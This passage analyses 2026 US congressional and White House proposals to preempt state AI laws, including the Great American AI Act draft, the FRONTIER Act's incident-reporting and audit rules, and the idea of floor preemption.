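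The Constitution limits how Congress can write such a law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures which laws to pass. A statute that replaces AI companies' state duties with federal ones easily satisfies that rule. A moratorium that blocks state laws without adding federal duties, like those proposed in 2025, is easier to challenge, although the Court has accepted a statute that bars states from regulating airline fares and leaves fares mostly to the market.

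Winning enough votes is the harder problem, because most bills need 60 in the Senate. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendation that the order had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework creates no legal obligations, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, identifies preempting state AI regulation as the framework's underlying goal.

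The White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). That phrase is about as vague as the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that critics attacked in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise. Two other recommendations are more definite. According to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), states could not regulate AI development at all or penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. For example, a state could prosecute a swindler who used a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, but could not fine the company that made the chatbot.

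States would keep their laws of general applicability, their zoning power over data centers, and their rules for how state agencies use AI in purchasing, policing and public schools. NetChoice noted in Tennessee that the protection for general laws would not extend to a child-safety law written only for chatbots.

The clearest federal duties the White House offered in return also concern children. Congress would require privacy protections and age checks for AI services that children are likely to use, as well as tools for parents to manage that use. Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* also lists limits on collecting children's data. None of these duties resembles the safety frameworks and incident reports that California requires from frontier developers.

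Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that Trump's framework would shield developers from lawsuits, create no new federal rulemaking agency and avoid mandatory licenses for training data. The technology industry praised the framework. Legislators in states with leading AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). EPIC, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

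### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties", in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

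The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the draft as preempting state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The draft itself, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Development means what a developer does before release, including training and fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The bar would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

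States could still have enforced general laws, allowed ordinary lawsuits for harm, and regulated how companies offer and use AI after release. A law requiring a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine would therefore have been fairly safe from preemption. The outcome would have been less clear for a chatbot law that required changes to how a company trains or tests its model before release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The analysis also predicted that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be affected most.

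Many of the draft's federal rules came from the state laws they would have replaced. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to enforce the federal rules.

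The draft's audit requirements went beyond those of any state law. Large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year to judge whether their frameworks were good enough, which Illinois's auditors will not do. The draft would also have protected licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had checked, except when an auditor's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model could have lost its license but would not have had to pay damages.

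The timing slightly favored developers. The draft did not delay the start of the bar on state laws, but it gave developers up to a year to begin their audits. The bar and the audit requirement would have expired at the same time.

### Opposition to the draft

Trahan faced criticism before the text was public. In a letter dated 21 May, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said it was "deeply troubled" that she was negotiating with Obernolte and urged her to reject any deal to preempt state laws. She had previously supported the coalition's campaign against preemption.

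The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes part of the commission's statement, which dismissed the draft as inadequate. McGuireWoods thought many companies were overestimating the draft's importance, since its main duties would apply only to developers of frontier models.

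Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption. They warned that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI advanced quickly. If AI moves that quickly, three years is a long freeze. The first SB 53 reports were only five months old, and legislators had already found gaps in the law by August. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state leaders as "once again on edge".

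The draft preserved state laws that regulate how companies use AI and state laws that apply to every business. Most state laws protecting children, workers and consumers are of these two kinds, so some critics overstated the draft's effect. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the draft would freeze such protections. The warning was more accurate for laws that also regulate training. A state could have required a chatbot company to block sexual conversations with minors, but might not have been able to require the company to test for them before release.

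Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it set a national standard for developing models while preserving states' ability to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She argued that 50 different state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China and do "little to improve consumer protections".

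The draft did not satisfy the other side either. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted it would get out of committee or pass the House.

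### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came from the same six members on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. It replaces the general bar on regulating development with a list of subjects. Under Section 9(b), reproduced in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

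- telling the public or the state how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- letting outsiders audit or verify that work; and
- reporting safety and security incidents to government.

Four savings clauses would protect other state laws. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the unfair competition and public nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. They could regulate businesses and people who use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers in building, testing or releasing models. They could also protect minors from harm by AI and control their own agencies' use of it.

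The narrower list covers most of what SB 53 requires, but it does not cover a "kill switch" like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, because that is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. On a plain reading, a state could require a developer to build a kill switch but could not require a safety report, which is an odd result. A developer would probably argue that a kill switch rule interferes with the federal scheme, but that is the kind of uncertain preemption claim that an express statute is supposed to avoid. The June draft would have blocked both requirements while it was in effect.

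H.R. 9925 also leaves open what "new" means. It could refer only to duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, which would leave the three existing frontier laws in place but prevent Massachusetts from enacting its own. Or it could refer to any duty beyond the federal ones, whenever adopted. The courts' presumption against preemption supports the first reading, while the sponsors' aim of a single standard supports the second. The answer would decide whether SB 53 survives. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date.

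The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model and does more than deploy it. The definition has no minimum size, although the main federal duties apply only to large companies. The incident-reporting area covers any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not just catastrophes. Virginia's failed chatbot bill would have made companies report users' deaths and suicide attempts. A company that had also built the chatbot's model could argue that H.R. 9925 blocked this duty for adult users, though the clause on minors would preserve it for children.

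In exchange, the federal rules became stronger in several ways. The deadline for most incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. "Loss of control" of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. State attorneys general could seek not only fines but also court orders, which SB 53 does not offer them. Their cases would have to pause if the Justice Department sued over the same violations.

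The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model, or its release, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law gives officials the power to do this. A first order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill would count a company as a large developer if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little, which the state laws' $500 million revenue test would exclude. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

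### Floor preemption

Both bills would, to different degrees, set a ceiling on what states can require. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption" in a section-by-section summary, Broadband Breakfast reported. State laws more protective than the federal bill would stand, and the bill would override weaker ones. The federal minimum wage works this way. States can set a higher rate, but employers must pay at least the federal rate even if the state's is lower.

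A federal floor would address state legislators' main objection, because they could keep fixing gaps as they found them. It would also protect people in states that have no frontier AI law. But it would give companies little of what they want from preemption, since the most demanding state laws would survive and only the weakest would give way. A strict floor might still reduce the patchwork in practice, because states would have less reason to add their own rules.

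Somebody would also have to decide which laws are "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast raised but did not answer. AI laws are harder to compare than minimum wages, which are single numbers. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly. A judge who compared whole statutes could strike down both the state's shorter deadline and its narrower definition, while one who compared them clause by clause could keep only the deadline. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by specifying in the bill how to compare the laws.

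### One audit rule under three versions

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

The June draft would have stopped the state from enforcing most of this rule for three years. A safety framework mostly covers how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, and the draft defined both as development. The state might have kept the part of the audit that covers what happens after release, such as how the company responds to incidents. Meanwhile, large developers would have faced a tougher federal audit. If Congress had done nothing by the end of the three years, the federal audit would have ended and the state could have enforced its own rule again.

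H.R. 9925 deals with the rule more directly, because audits of a developer's catastrophic risk practices are one of the three areas it bars states from regulating. If a state adopted such a rule after the bill became law, the bill would block it indefinitely. Whether an older rule like Illinois's survived would depend on the meaning of "new". If that means "beyond the federal duties", the Illinois audit might survive where it repeats the federal one, since H.R. 9925 also requires large developers to get a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

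If H.R. 9925 displaced the state rule, some companies would face no audit, because the two rules test size differently. For example, the state rule would cover a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years, but the federal rule would not. A state requirement to audit how a chatbot protects children would survive under the clause on minors, even if it applied only to AI companies.

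If the federal law were only a floor, the state could keep auditing that developer, because its rule would protect people where the federal law did not. An identical state rule would add little for companies already audited under federal law, and one auditor could probably satisfy both. The state could also require an adequacy review for companies below the "very large" threshold.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 | Floor version |
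|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state audit rule survive? | Mostly not | No, if it counts as "new" | Yes, where it is stricter than federal law |
| How long does the bar last? | Three years | No end date | Stricter rules are not barred |
| Federal audit of whether a company follows its framework | Twice a year | Once a year | Depends on the final text |
| Federal review of whether safeguards are adequate | Twice a year for large developers | At least every six months for very large developers | Depends on the final text |

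### The Senate proposals and children's safety

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released her own discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House framework. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) described it as the clearest example at the time of how Congress could turn the framework into a statute. But Alston & Bird found that the draft differed notably from the framework on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The text published by her office has a section on preemption alongside titles on copyright and other federal rules.

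In 2025 she had said Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked state laws (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025). This suggests a trade in which Republicans who worry about children's safety could accept preemption of state AI laws in return for federal protection of children online. The White House framework offers a version of this trade, combining preemption with age checks and parental controls.

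Whether states would gain from that trade depends on whether the federal child-safety law would let them keep stricter rules. Connecticut and Washington State already restrict how companion chatbots treat minors, and a weaker federal law that replaced theirs would leave children in those states less protected. H.R. 9925 avoids this problem by leaving child safety to the states, but it therefore contains no new protection for children to offer in a bargain. Congress could take one from another bill, since the Future of Privacy Forum had counted five major federal chatbot bills by June.

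A different Senate proposal emerged in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, generally a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care would be hard to reconcile with the White House's wish to shield developers from lawsuits, but it would give states and safety groups more in return for preemption than the March framework did.

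On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). The gap between his bill and the White House's "minimally burdensome" standard shows how little agreement there is on what federal law should require, apart from the question of how it should affect state law.

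### The defense bill and the new House

When Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in 2025, a group of House members wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any "sweeping moratorium" in the bill (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The 2026 defense bill looks like a less promising route. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's attempts to override state laws did not mention that bill and treated January as the next stage.

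Democrats take control of the House that month. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Her move to a floor brings her bill closer to what its critics in her party want. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still called it the leading bill.

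Even if a floor passed a Democratic House, it would probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump would have little reason to sign a law that left the strictest state rules in place. One possible compromise would set a ceiling on a few subjects where the federal rule is at least as strict as any state's, such as the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and a floor for everything else. Companies would get one reporting system, and states would lose little that they now have.

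The change in control of the House matters most for proposals that offer states nothing. House Republicans passed a moratorium on their own in 2025, but they will no longer be able to do so from January.
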